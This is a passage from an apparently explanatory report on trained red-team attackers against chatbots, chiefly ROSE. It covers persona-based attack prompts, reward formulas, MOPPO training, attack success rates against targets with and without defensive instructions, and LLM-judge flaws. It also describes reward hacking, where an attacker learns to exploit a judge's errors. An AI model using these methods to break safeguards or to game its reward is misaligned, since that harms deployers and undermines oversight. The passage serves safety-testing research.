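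Test prompts can also be built from what people have already typed. WildTeaming, a 2024 method, searched logged chatbot conversations for tricks that users had tried against safety rules. A language model then combined these tricks with other harmful requests. Real attackers could use these tricks, since users already have, and the tricks preserve some of the way users write. But a program chooses the combinations, so how often each one appears needn't match the logs.

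The Wild-Jailbreak prompts in ROSE's experiments come from another project with a similar name. Ding and colleagues describe them as part of a collection of more than 107,000 prompts gathered from online sources. Such collections probably contain more successful attacks than ordinary logs, because people are more likely to share an attack that worked. They also become outdated. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to fewer than 3% of the prompts in each of the two sets that Ding and colleagues used.

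### Inventing the person who asks

Some researchers give the attacker a persona, a description of the person it should write as. *PersonaTeaming* adds personas to RainbowPlus, a program that repeatedly rewrites harmful requests to fit various categories of risk and styles of attack. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, used two experts, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two everyday users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. The everyday users' personas included details such as age, religion and wealth.

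GPT-4o rewrote the requests, answered them and judged its own answers. Each version of the method produced 2,000 prompts.

| Persona | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% |
| Political strategist | 18% |
| Historical revisionist | 28% |

The paper's largest reported improvement, 144.1%, comes from the historical revisionist persona, which least resembles an ordinary user. With the everyday personas, the success rate rose by only two percentage points, and another run might show no difference.

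The everyday personas make the wording more realistic but not the request. Each prompt still starts from HarmBench, a stored list of harmful requests, so the yoga instructor persona is used to reword a request that few yoga instructors would make. In another version, a language model invents a persona to suit each request, such as a "copyright violator". That may make the pairing more believable, but it doesn't show how many such people use the chatbot.

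The May 2026 version of *PersonaTeaming* acknowledges that automated personas only approximate real people's perspectives. It also describes an interface in which testers write their own personas and edit the prompts, which 11 people from industry tried. Participants were more reluctant to make a prompt more harmful when they wrote as "I" than when they described somebody else. A tester who wants realistic everyday users might therefore get milder prompts from first-person personas, though 11 people are too few to establish this.

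### Comparing simulated users with real ones

Outside safety testing, Liu and colleagues checked more directly whether language models behave like users. They took 1,000 conversations from two public collections and summarised the task in each, such as writing a CV for an accounting job. Seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks with a chatbot. The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight points, including the users' goals, emotions, personal details and grammatical errors.

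Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 when playing a human user with no specified persona, and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. The simulated users also praised the chatbot much more and disclosed more about themselves. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to, so tests that rely on them may make chatbots look better than they are.

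Detailed personas made some of these differences larger. Liu and colleagues compared how often simulated and real users mentioned things like their age, family or plans, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 100 for distributions with no overlap. For GPT-5.2, the distance was 58.0 with a generic persona and 91.5 with a detailed one. It also rose for the other two prompted models. A model told that it is a newly diagnosed diabetic will probably keep mentioning this, while a real patient may just ask what to have for lunch.

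UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came much closer, with a distance of 22.7. Part of its advantage may come from its training data, which included one of the collections that the test conversations came from.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They recruited 451 people to play the customers and tested 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same customer-service model. The model completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

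The differences in behaviour help explain why. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at the start, whereas a person might only mention wanting to return something and leave the agent to ask for the order number.

Zhou and colleagues combine behaviour, task outcomes and users' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. UserLM scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Training on real messages may help a model sound like a user without helping it follow a complicated role. Better instructions aren't an easy solution either. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks.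 Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also reports significant differences between people and simulated users in an almost identical setting. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, presents simulators as an effective, low-cost substitute for real users. These findings are compatible if the purpose is to rank chatbots, because a simulator that added ten points to every chatbot's score would still rank them correctly, even though every success rate would be wrong.

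Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested safety. Liu and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of one collection, and Zhou and colleagues' participants played ordinary customers. It is unclear whether the error would make the target look more or less safe than it is in a safety test. A polite simulated attacker might accept a refusal that an angry person would argue with, which would make the target look safer. A talkative one might supply a false excuse that few people would bother to invent, which would make the target look less safe.

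*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used language models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. A moderation filter still flagged 184 of the rewrites, and tests found no significant differences between these and the originals. Machine wording may therefore matter little when the content stays the same. But the posts were material for other tasks, not requests to the model, and a sample of 184 pairs could miss a difference of a few percentage points.

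Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat part of a simulated test, with easy and hard tasks from every domain, to see whether the conclusions hold. The library could ask twenty volunteers to try to get a loan record out of its chatbot, then compare their messages and success rate with the attacker's. Their attempts would show how people word such a request and what they do after a refusal, but not how often real visitors try this, because the volunteers would be playing a role.

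## Combining the objectives in one training run

ROSE scores every test prompt for harm, topic, wording, consistency with the clean prompt and readability. A prompt that scores well on one objective often scores badly on another, but the training algorithm requires a single number to determine whether the prompt becomes more likely. A weighted sum is the simplest way to get one.

### What goes wrong with a weighted sum

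Suppose the library can choose between three attackers. Toxicity is the judge's score for how harmful the answers are, from 0 to 1.

| Attacker | Toxicity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one question that causes a leak | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Asks varied questions, some of which cause leaks | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Asks varied but harmless questions | 0.00 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the repetitive attacker wins easily. The mixed attacker beats it only if topic diversity counts more than 2.1 times as much as toxicity. But the harmless attacker beats the mixed one whenever topic diversity counts more than toxicity, so the mixed attacker doesn't win with any pair of weights, though it is probably the one the library wants.

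Averages can also hide the problem. An attacker that repeats the leak in one prompt out of three and asks harmless questions in the other two has an average toxicity of 0.30 and an average diversity of 0.41. These averages make it look better than the mixed attacker, but it never writes a prompt that is both harmful and new. To prevent this, the program has to combine the scores for each prompt before averaging them, using something other than a sum.

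Rewards that vary more also have more influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied this in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no value network and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. If the rewards are unrelated to each other, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the sum

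With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. A Llama model wrote simple English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability.

Changing the weights doesn't always help. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, the smallest model learned to keep its answers short, but its correctness fell at first. With a larger model, lowering the weight on length to three quarters and then to half changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of one quarter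 made a clear difference. The researchers conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward whatever the weights.

Training on a weighted sum can make one objective worse even when a step that improves both is available. Suppose the library's attacker can ask more about novels or add more everyday detail. Asking about novels raises toxicity by 4 units and lowers diversity by 2, while adding detail raises both by 1. With equal weights, each change adds 2 to the sum, so training does both. Toxicity then rises by 5 and diversity falls by 1, although adding only the detail would have improved both.

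In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the weighted step and search nearby for one that does more for the objective that gains least. This correction can end up favouring an objective that the user considers minor, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its weight. They tested the method on summarising and safety training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so training an attacker model would be a new use for it.

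### The composite reward

Ding and colleagues replace part of the sum with the harmonic mean,

H(a, b) = 2ab / (a + b)

which is always less than twice the smaller score. ROSE's composite reward is

H( H(toxicity, topic diversity), consistency )

if the wording score is above 0.4. Otherwise, the program multiplies this result by the wording score, which is the harmonic mean of the diversity scores for words and sentences.

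For a prompt with a toxicity of 0.9, a topic diversity of 0.1 and a consistency of 0.3, the harmonic mean of the first two is 0.18. Combining that with the consistency gives 0.225. If the diversity is 0.3 for words and 0.4 for sentences, the wording score is about 0.34. That score is below the threshold, so the final reward is 0.225 × 0.34, or about 0.077.

The lowest scores affect the reward most. Before the wording penalty, raising toxicity from 0.9 to 1.0 would increase the reward only from 0.225 to 0.226, while raising topic diversity from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase it to 0.313. The legal document in ROSE's case study had a toxicity of 0.98 but a consistency of 0.01, so its reward could be at most 0.02.

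The formula still contains weights, though they are less visible. Without the wording penalty, it is the same as

1 / composite = 1 / (4 × toxicity) + 1 / (4 × topic diversity) + 1 / (2 × consistency)

so consistency counts twice as much as either of the others. And when topic diversity is low, toxicity soon stops mattering. In the example, an answer with a toxicity of only 0.2 would earn 0.185, which is 82% of the reward for a toxicity of 0.9. This may be one reason why ROSE's attacker succeeds less often than earlier trained attackers.

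The reward jumps at the threshold. With the same three main scores, it is 0.09 for a wording score of 0.40 and 0.225 for a wording score of 0.41. Swapping a few words can therefore raise the reward more than finding a new topic. Above the threshold, more varied wording doesn't increase the reward, which at least stops the attacker from pursuing it endlessly. But the wording score depends on the other prompts, so the reward for an unchanged prompt can drop by 60% after the attacker writes something similar.

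It isn't clear how often prompts cross the threshold. *RedTopic*'s successful prompts against GPT-4o have an average word score of 0.22 and an average sentence score of 0.52, which give a wording score of 0.31. If training measures diversity the same way, a typical successful prompt still incurs the penalty.

The harmonic mean also needs positive scores. A cosine can be slightly negative. If one input is 0.018 and the other is −0.020, the formula gives 0.36, a high reward for a nearly harmless answer. A program that uses this formula should set negative scores to zero.

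### Two bonuses and a penalty

The composite is one of four rewards in ROSE's reward vector:

( −KL divergence, exploration bonus, composite, non-gibberish score )

The KL term penalises drift from the reference model. The exploration bonus, taken from CALM, is large only for tokens that are rare in both the current episode and the whole run.

The non-gibberish score comes from a publicly available classifier that rates from 0 to 1 how much a text resembles grammatical, coherent language. Without this score, an attacker could earn the exploration bonus and the diversity scores by writing nonsense. *RedTopic* also uses the classifier in its definition of a successful attack, which requires scores of at least 0.5 for both readability and toxicity.

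The non-gibberish reward is the easy one in ROSE. Gemma writes fluent text before any training, and a polite question about opening hours would score well. Liu, Dong and colleagues recommend giving an easy reward only when the model has also earned the hard one. When they rewarded short answers only if they were correct, their method's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. ROSE gives the non-gibberish reward unconditionally, so an attacker can earn it with harmless prompts.

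### MOPPO step by step

Multi-Objective Proximal Policy Optimization (MOPPO) is a version of PPO that keeps the four rewards separate for most of each training step:

1. The attacker writes 64 prompts, the target answers them, and the program computes four rewards for each.
2. The program draws a preference vector ω, which contains one weight per reward.
3. The value network predicts all four rewards at each token, and the program computes four advantages.
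4. The program normalises each kind of advantage separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. The program multiplies the four normalised advantages by their weights and adds them up.
6. The program updates the attacker and the value network. It goes through the batch four times in groups of eight prompts, which makes 32 updates.

For each reward, the advantage in step 3 starts from the surprise at each token,

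δ = reward + γ × (prediction after the token) − (prediction before it)

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that γ is 1 and the predicted composite is 0.10 before the attacker writes "neighbour" and 0.15 afterwards. The surprise is then 0.05. The advantage of a token is its own surprise plus the surprises at later tokens, which count less the further away they are.

Multi-objective training commonly uses separate predictions and advantages for each objective. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) uses them to train language models on several human preferences at once, but subtracts the KL penalty from every objective. In MOPPO, the KL term is a separate objective.

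### Why normalise each advantage separately

Suppose a prompt is 0.05 better than expected on the composite and 0.30 worse on readability. A plain sum gives −0.25, so training makes the prompt less likely. But if each difference is one standard deviation for its objective, the normalised advantages are 1 and −1. With MOPPO's average weights of 2.55 and 0.85, the weighted sum is 1.70, so training makes the prompt more likely.

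Experiments outside safety testing support separate normalisation. Standard GRPO adds up the rewards before normalising them. If one of two answers receives no reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it receives one reward or both. Liu, Dong and colleagues normalise each reward before adding them, which preserves the difference. In a test of calling software tools, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for standard GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%.

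However, normalisation magnifies even trivial differences. If all 64 prompts in a batch score between 0.98 and 0.99 for readability, that 0.01 difference influences training as much as a large difference would in another batch. Normalisation also stops the KL term from pulling harder towards the reference model as the attacker moves away from it, because doubling every prompt's KL penalty leaves the normalised advantages unchanged.

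### One random number for four weights

In ROSE's settings, a single random number u determines the whole preference vector. This number lies between 1.2 and 2 and averages about 1.7.

| Reward | Formula for the weight | At u = 1.2 | Average | At u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 1.5 × u | 1.80 | 2.55 | 3.00 |
| Non-gibberish score | 0.5 × u | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| KL term | 0.03 × (3.4 − u) | 0.066 | 0.05 | 0.042 |
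| Exploration bonus | 0.03 × (3.4 − u) | 0.066 | 0.05 | 0.042 |

The random draw only changes how much the composite and the non-gibberish score count compared with the KL term and the exploration bonus. The composite always has three times the weight of the non-gibberish score, and its formula fixes the balance between toxicity and topic diversity.

MOPPO takes the idea of random preferences from *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019). The policy in that paper receives the preference as an input, so it can learn to behave differently for each preference, and a user can choose a preference after training. ROSE's attacker never receives the preference vector, so it has to use the same policy for every draw. Over many steps, the random weights have roughly the same effect as their averages, with some added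 noise. The noise might help the attacker explore, but it can't produce a range of attackers with different trade-offs.

### Training the value network

The value network has its own loss, which changes during training:

(1 − λ) × error on each reward + λ × error on the weighted sum

Both errors are squared, and λ gradually increases, so the network first has to predict every reward accurately and later only their weighted sum. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan use the same gradual shift so that each stage of training can start from the result of the previous one.

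Prediction errors for different objectives can cancel in the weighted sum. If the prediction is 0.2 too high for the composite and 0.6 too low for readability, then with the average weights, the weighted error is 2.55 × 0.2 − 0.85 × 0.6 = 0, so the second part of the loss is zero. These errors cancel for every value of u because the two weights always have the same ratio. But MOPPO normalises the four advantages separately, so the errors may no longer cancel when it updates the attacker.

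### What the printed formula leaves out

The paper gives the policy loss as the average of

r × (ω · A)

where r is PPO's probability ratio and A is the vector of normalised advantages. The formula doesn't include PPO's clipping. This matters because MOPPO makes 32 updates from each batch, and in Schulman and colleagues' robot tasks, training without clipping or a penalty did worse than acting at random. The settings do list a threshold for the ratio, which suggests that the program limits it in some way.

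The policy loss also lacks a minus sign. The paper adds this loss to the value loss. Minimising the total would make good prompts less likely, while maximising it would make the value network's predictions worse. The attacker improved in the experiments, so the code presumably includes the minus sign.

Someone who implemented MOPPO from the printed formula alone would not get the same results as Ding and colleagues. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for trained attackers, notes that small differences in implementation make current algorithms hard to compare, and provides shared code for them.

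### What changes when a part is missing

*RedTopic* tests the parts of the method by changing one at a time, with GPT-4o as the target. The last column of the table gives the topic yield per 100 attempts, which is the attack success rate multiplied by the average topic score of the successful prompts, not a count of topics.

| Version | Attack success rate | Topic score | Topic yield |
|---|---|---|---|
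| Complete method | 23.6% | 0.136 | 3.23 |
| No consistency reward | 61.8% | 0.028 | 1.72 |
| Categories of harm instead of everyday situations | 6.7% | 0.283 | 1.89 |
| News snippets as clean prompts | 20.7% | 0.126 | 2.59 |
| Reddit questions as clean prompts | 7.9% | 0.236 | 2.51 |
| PPO instead of MOPPO | 21.4% | 0.159 | 3.22 |

Removing the consistency reward has the largest effect on success. It more than doubles the attacker's success rate, but makes its topics almost as repetitive as those of earlier trained attackers. The consistency reward keeps topics varied because every attempt starts from a different situation and the attacker has to stay close to it. Part of the drop in the topic score probably comes from the larger number of successes.

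The success rate also depends on the clean prompts. It fell by two thirds when questions from Reddit replaced the default snippets of Reddit posts, perhaps because a question leaves the attacker less freedom to write a harmful prompt that still fits it. Clean prompts from real chat logs might lower the success rate as well, since people often ask chatbots questions.

The researchers also added the topic score to DiveR-CT and CALM. DiveR-CT's success rate fell from 80% to 48%, while its topic yield rose from 1.35 to 2.31. CALM's success rate fell from 83% to 52%, and its topic yield rose from 0.88 to 1.88. The complete method's yield is still 40% higher than DiveR-CT's, which *RedTopic* attributes to its reward design and MOPPO. But the method yields almost the same with PPO as with MOPPO, so the gap must come mainly from something else, such as the composite or the everyday situations.

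### PPO and MOPPO over several runs

According to *RedTopic*, PPO converges early on easy rewards such as the non-gibberish score and doesn't trade them off to improve the composite, which then declines. MOPPO keeps exploring and continues to raise the composite. MOPPO's success rate also varied less between runs (23.6% ± 7.7 percentage points) than PPO's (21.4% ± 15.9 percentage points).

Ding and colleagues ran each algorithm with three random seeds. If the figures after "plus or minus" are standard deviations over these runs, they are weak evidence that MOPPO's results vary less. If the two algorithms were equally variable and their results normally distributed, the standard deviations would differ by at least this much in MOPPO's favour about 19% of the time. The difference of two percentage points in average success rate is also far too small to distinguish from chance.

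MOPPO differs from PPO in its separate predictions, normalisation, random weights and value loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The researchers chose MOPPO's average weights so that each reward would initially have about the same influence as under PPO. The normalisation can therefore make a difference only when the spread of a reward changes during training. If readability scores become twice as variable, their influence doubles under PPO but stays the same under MOPPO. Running PPO with normalised advantages and fixed weights would show how much the random weights add.

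### Other ways to build the composite

*RedTopic* compares training curves for the composite and three alternatives. When MOPPO received all the scores separately, the diversity scores overshadowed toxicity and readability. Using two harmonic means, one for toxicity, consistency and readability and one for the three diversity scores, also worked less well than the composite. *RedTopic* concludes that the harmonic mean works best for objectives that compete, such as toxicity and topic diversity.

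When rewarded with a single harmonic mean of all six scores, the attacker focused on the scores that were easier to raise. This is surprising, since a harmonic mean gives the most credit for raising the lowest score. The attacker may have done this because some low scores are easy to raise, so it could improve its reward by changing a few words without finding a new topic.

The researchers also varied the threshold for the wording score. At 0.2, the wording was less varied, but the rest of the composite improved more. Above 0.6, the threshold was apparently too hard to reach, and the wording score was again lower. They chose 0.4, which encouraged wider exploration late in training but could slow progress on the main part of the composite. Topic diversity hardly changed with the threshold, which supports rewarding it directly instead of relying on varied wording to produce it.

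Longer prompts make training faster but less stable. For targets with defensive standing instructions, Ding and colleagues chose speed, doubling the prompt length limit to 80 tokens and also doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The curves for thresholds and prompt lengths come from particular runs, and the success rate varied so much between seeds that another run might rank similar settings differently.

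### Fixed weights, constraints and sampled preferences

Fixed weights let a tester set how much each objective counts relative to the others. They are easy to report and reproduce, but the tester can't predict the success rate from them. With constraints, the tester chooses a minimum success rate instead. Zhao and colleagues compared curiosity-driven red teaming, which uses a fixed weight on unsafety, with their own DiveR-CT, which uses a threshold.

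| Fixed weight on unsafety | Attack success rate | Threshold for unsafety | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.8% ± 1.3 | 0.9 | 86.9% ± 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 69.2% ± 2.8 | 0.7 | 68.6% ± 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 44.4% ± 5.5 | 0.5 | 48.5% ± 0.3 |

The thresholds predict the success rates well. With fixed weights, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.4 reduces the success rate by 18 percentage points, and lowering it by another 0.1 reduces it by a further 25. Results also vary more between runs with fixed weights. At matching success rates, the variety of words differed little, so the main benefit of the constraint in this comparison is control over the success rate.

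A constraint fails when the attacker can't meet it. DiveR-CT's adjustable weight on unsafety has a maximum, which it reached early in one of Zhao and colleagues' runs. If the target is too resistant for the attacker ever to reach the threshold, the weight stays at its maximum, and the method becomes a weighted sum that strongly favours harm. *RedRFT* proposes a more stable rule for adjusting the weight, but the threshold would still be out of reach, so the library would have to lower it after seeing the results.

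Sampled preferences are most useful when the attacker receives them as an input. The policy in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) works this way, so one trained model can offer many trade-offs. *One Model for All* (2026) puts the preference vector at the start of the prompt and trains the model to make its rewards match those numbers. A tester could then ask the same attacker for frequent leaks in one test and unusual leaks in another. But the attacker may do badly on preferences that were rare in training, and exceeding a requested reward counts as an error because the model is trained to match it exactly.

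If an attacker doesn't receive the preference among objectives as an input, a tester who wants several trade-offs has to train several attackers. With ROSE's settings, five attackers would send the target model 51,200 prompts during training. An attacker that receives the preference could cover the same five trade-offs in one run of 10,240 prompts. It would have only about 2,000 prompts to learn each trade-off, though what it learns for one might also help with the others.

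## What ROSE found and how far its judge supports it

ROSE's reward and training algorithm are designed to produce an attacker that succeeds often and covers many topics. Ding and colleagues report that it beats eight other sources of prompts on scores that combine success and coverage. But its success rate is far below that of earlier trained attackers, and the same judge supplied the training reward and counted the successes.

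### The set-up

Ding and colleagues trained their attacker, Gemma 2 2B, against seven target models. They class Qwen-turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 as closed models. The open ones are Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All seven date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

The other prompts come from three fixed-prompt benchmarks, one of them in two sets, and from four earlier kinds of trained attacker. Every method contributes 10,240 prompts, the same number that ROSE's attacker generates during training (160 steps of 64 prompts). The published algorithm returns all of those training prompts as its output, so the researchers may have scored them, although the paper doesn't say so.

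A success rate averaged over a whole training run includes the attacker's early failures. If the rate rose steadily from 10% to 90%, the average would be 50%, but the finished attacker would succeed 90% of the time.

The curiosity-driven attacker's 98.6% success rate against Gemma 2 9B makes this reading less likely, at least for the older attackers. It failed with only about 143 prompts, slightly more than two batches, so if it had been scored from its first step, it would have had to learn almost immediately.

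### The combined scores and their parts

The researchers calculate two combined scores. For the first, they take the successes, meaning answers that the judge scores above 0.5 for toxicity, and multiply each one's topic diversity by the answer's readability score. They then average these products and multiply the average by the attack success rate (ASR). The second score replaces topic diversity with the harmonic mean of toxicity and topic diversity, often called an F1 score.

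These are the averages over the seven targets, with topic diversity in hundredths:

| Source of prompts | ASR | Topic diversity | Topic diversity × ASR | F1 × ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV-28K | 37.5% | 5.43 | 1.77% | 2.54% |
| Latent-Jailbreak | 36.5% | 8.36 | 2.83% | 3.95% |
| Wild-Jailbreak, first set | 54.1% | 4.67 | 2.48% | 3.85% |
| Wild-Jailbreak, second set | 56.0% | 3.97 | 2.39% | 3.73% |
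| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.2% | 2.09 | 1.80% | 2.71% |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.0% | 2.93 | 2.55% | 3.97% |
| DiveR-CT | 81.5% | 2.82 | 2.35% | 3.59% |
| CALM | 84.0% | 2.62 | 2.23% | 3.42% |
| ROSE | 50.3% | 8.90 | 4.00% | 5.89% |

ROSE leads on both combined scores, but the two measure nearly the same thing. With a toxicity of 0.9 and a topic diversity of 0.09, their harmonic mean (F1) is 0.164, and increasing toxicity to 1.0 raises it only to 0.165. The F1 column therefore mostly repeats the topic column and adds little independent support.

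ROSE beats Latent-Jailbreak and the other trained attackers for different reasons. Its topic score is only slightly higher than Latent-Jailbreak's (8.90 against 8.36), so it beats that list mainly by succeeding more often. It succeeds only about 60% as often as the other trained attackers, but beats them because its topic score is at least three times theirs.

The results for single targets, in order of ROSE's success rate, show another pattern:

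| Target | ROSE's ASR | ROSE's topic diversity | ROSE's product | Best product of any other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.0% | 15.86 | 3.65% | 2.39% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 9.95 | 3.91% | 2.25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | 9.78 | 4.15% | 3.55% |
| Qwen-turbo | 53.3% | 7.52 | 4.01% | 2.94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.9% | 7.49 | 4.64% | 4.29% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3% | 7.24 | 4.51% | 4.40% |
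| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.1% | 4.43 | 3.10% | 2.67% |

Topic diversity falls at every step as the success rate rises. Some of this is probably because the score is based on nearest neighbours, and successful prompts tend to be further apart when there are fewer of them. Latent-Jailbreak shows a similar pattern, although its prompts are fixed. Its topic score is 2.55 on Qwen-turbo, where half of its prompts succeed, and 12.31 on DeepSeek-R1, where about a fifth do.

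The product is therefore a poor measure of a target's safety. DeepSeek-R1 failed three times as often as Gemini under ROSE's attack, yet Gemini has the higher product and would look more vulnerable. At best, the product can rank attackers against the same target.

Even then, some of the leads are small. ROSE's product is 74% above the next best on GPT-4o but only 8% above it on Llama and 2.5% on the distilled model. The paper gives a single figure for each method and target. The success rate of the later version of the method varied by 7.7 percentage points between runs on GPT-4o, so another run could easily reverse the smallest leads.

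### Where a stored list succeeds more often

Both sets of Wild-Jailbreak prompts have a higher average success rate than ROSE and beat it on four of the seven targets. The first set succeeds on 84.7% of tries against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 23.0% for ROSE, but on only 2.7% against GPT-4o.

The most likely reason for such a range is that these prompts put many requests into the same long templates. A model that has learned to resist a template will fail on almost none of the requests inside it, while other models may fail on nearly all of them. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o against these published templates, although the results can't show that.

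The old list would have been a much better test than ROSE for a library that wanted to know whether a visitor could break a Gemini-based chatbot with something copied from the internet. ROSE is worth using on a model like GPT-4o, which already refuses the well-known tricks.

### Two average ranks for the same experiment

ROSE has an average rank of 1.07 among the nine methods in the main results and 2.20 in the longer appendix table, which uses different columns. The 1.07 covers only the two combined scores on seven targets, or 14 comparisons. ROSE comes first in 13 of them and second in one, behind the curiosity-driven attacker on the distilled model.

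ROSE's overall rank of 2.20 matches the average of its ranks on five measures. It ranks seventh of nine on attack success rate (ASR), which measures only how often a method provokes unsafe answers, and first on topic diversity, F1 and the two combined scores. Those four measures all include topic diversity, which ROSE's reward also includes.

### Targets with defensive instructions

Companies often give a deployed model standing instructions to put safety first. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with such instructions on the four closed models, choosing one of nine versions at random for each answer. They also strengthened the attacker with longer prompts, a higher learning rate and advice to hide its intentions.

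| Target | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Topic diversity without | Topic diversity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 53.3% | 51.9% | 7.52 | 12.34 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 32.7% | 9.95 | 16.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.0% | 19.2% | 15.86 | 21.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.1% | 28.8% | 4.43 | 14.88 |

The paper describes this as "a nearly consistent ASR". That is fair for Qwen-turbo and arguable for GPT-4o and Gemini, but the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 fell by more than half, even though the attacker was stronger. The simple instruction evidently helped that model a great deal.

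The combined score moved the other way, rising on DeepSeek-R1 from 3.10% to 4.28%. By the paper's preferred measure, the attack therefore worked better with the defence in place, even though the defence blocked most of it. Fewer successes can't fully explain the higher topic scores, because Qwen-turbo's topic score rose by almost two thirds while its ASR hardly changed. The longer prompts or the new template probably contributed. Since the researchers changed the attacker and the target together, and report no results for other attackers against the defended targets, the test can't separate the effect of the defence from that of the stronger attack.

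### One model as trainer and examiner

All these success rates depend on the judge, which according to the paper is GPT-4o both during training and in the final count. The judge reads the test prompt and the answer and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 or more means the answer helps with the harmful request.

The instructions to the judge are careful in places. They state that an answer isn't unsafe just because it mentions a dangerous subject, and that a violation must contain something that enables harm. One worked example, a story about a bomb maker with no useful detail, scores 0.00.

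Another example undermines this by giving a score of 0.73 to a story in which the bomb maker kills people, because the story names the explosive, a substance that any encyclopedia mentions. A judge that follows this example will count a crime story as a success once it includes one technical word.

The form that the judge fills in also has a weakness. It labels the attacker's prompt "Intention", and the judge has to decide whether the answer supports that intention. The attacker therefore controls what the judge takes the user to want. If the prompt requests something that sounds wicked but hurts nobody, a cooperative answer supports a "harmful" intention by definition.

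The paper's case study may be an example of this. The excited message about a ride in a stolen car, described earlier, scored 0.99, the same as a worked example in which a story lists the ingredients of a bomb. People can disagree about whether the message is harmful at all, but few would call it as harmful as the bomb story.

As evidence for the judge, Ding and colleagues report that language models agreed with each other on more than 83% of toxicity judgements. They did not compare any judgements with human labels. The chart behind the 83% figure has GPT-4o-mini on its shared axis, so it seems to compare that smaller model with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-max. With 0.5 as the dividing line, the shares printed on the chart add up to about 89%, 83% and 85% agreement. Each model called roughly half of the answers unsafe, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement.

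Agreement of this kind is evidence that the scores aren't noise, but they could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may make the same errors, such as classifying a crime story as a real crime.

### How an attacker learns to please a judge

Suppose that, on ordinary messages, the library's judge catches 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags only 2% of safe answers. But when the chatbot writes a scene in which an invented librarian gossips about an invented reader's loans, the judge wrongly flags it as a leak 80% of the time.

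An attacker that asks cleverly about real loans gets a leak in 30% of its attempts, and the judge flags about 28% of the answers. If the attacker asks for gossip scenes instead, the judge flags 80%. Training therefore shifts the attacker towards asking for scenes, and by the end the library measures an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%, although the attacker obtains no real loan records. Checking the judge before training would have missed the problem, because visitors almost never ask for such scenes.

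This is reward hacking, a known risk in research on trained attackers. Zhao and colleagues say that DiveR-CT reduces "reward overoptimization" because it stops rewarding toxicity once the average passes a threshold. ROSE also has some protection, because its harmonic mean adds little reward when an already high toxicity score rises further. But an attacker still gains a lot by getting the judge to score a harmless answer 0.5 instead of 0.

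Topic diversity can amplify the effect of the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one answer about tax forms among a thousand real successes about hacking, the tax answer contributes more to the topic score than any of the real successes, because it has no close neighbours. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) is relevant to such errors.

That study found that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit violence. An attacker rewarded for leaving familiar topics is likely to move into fields where the judge is weak.

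### What people find when they check the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of judges that used 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and passed the answers through StrongREJECT, an automatic judge. People then rated only the answers it flagged as harmful, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked.

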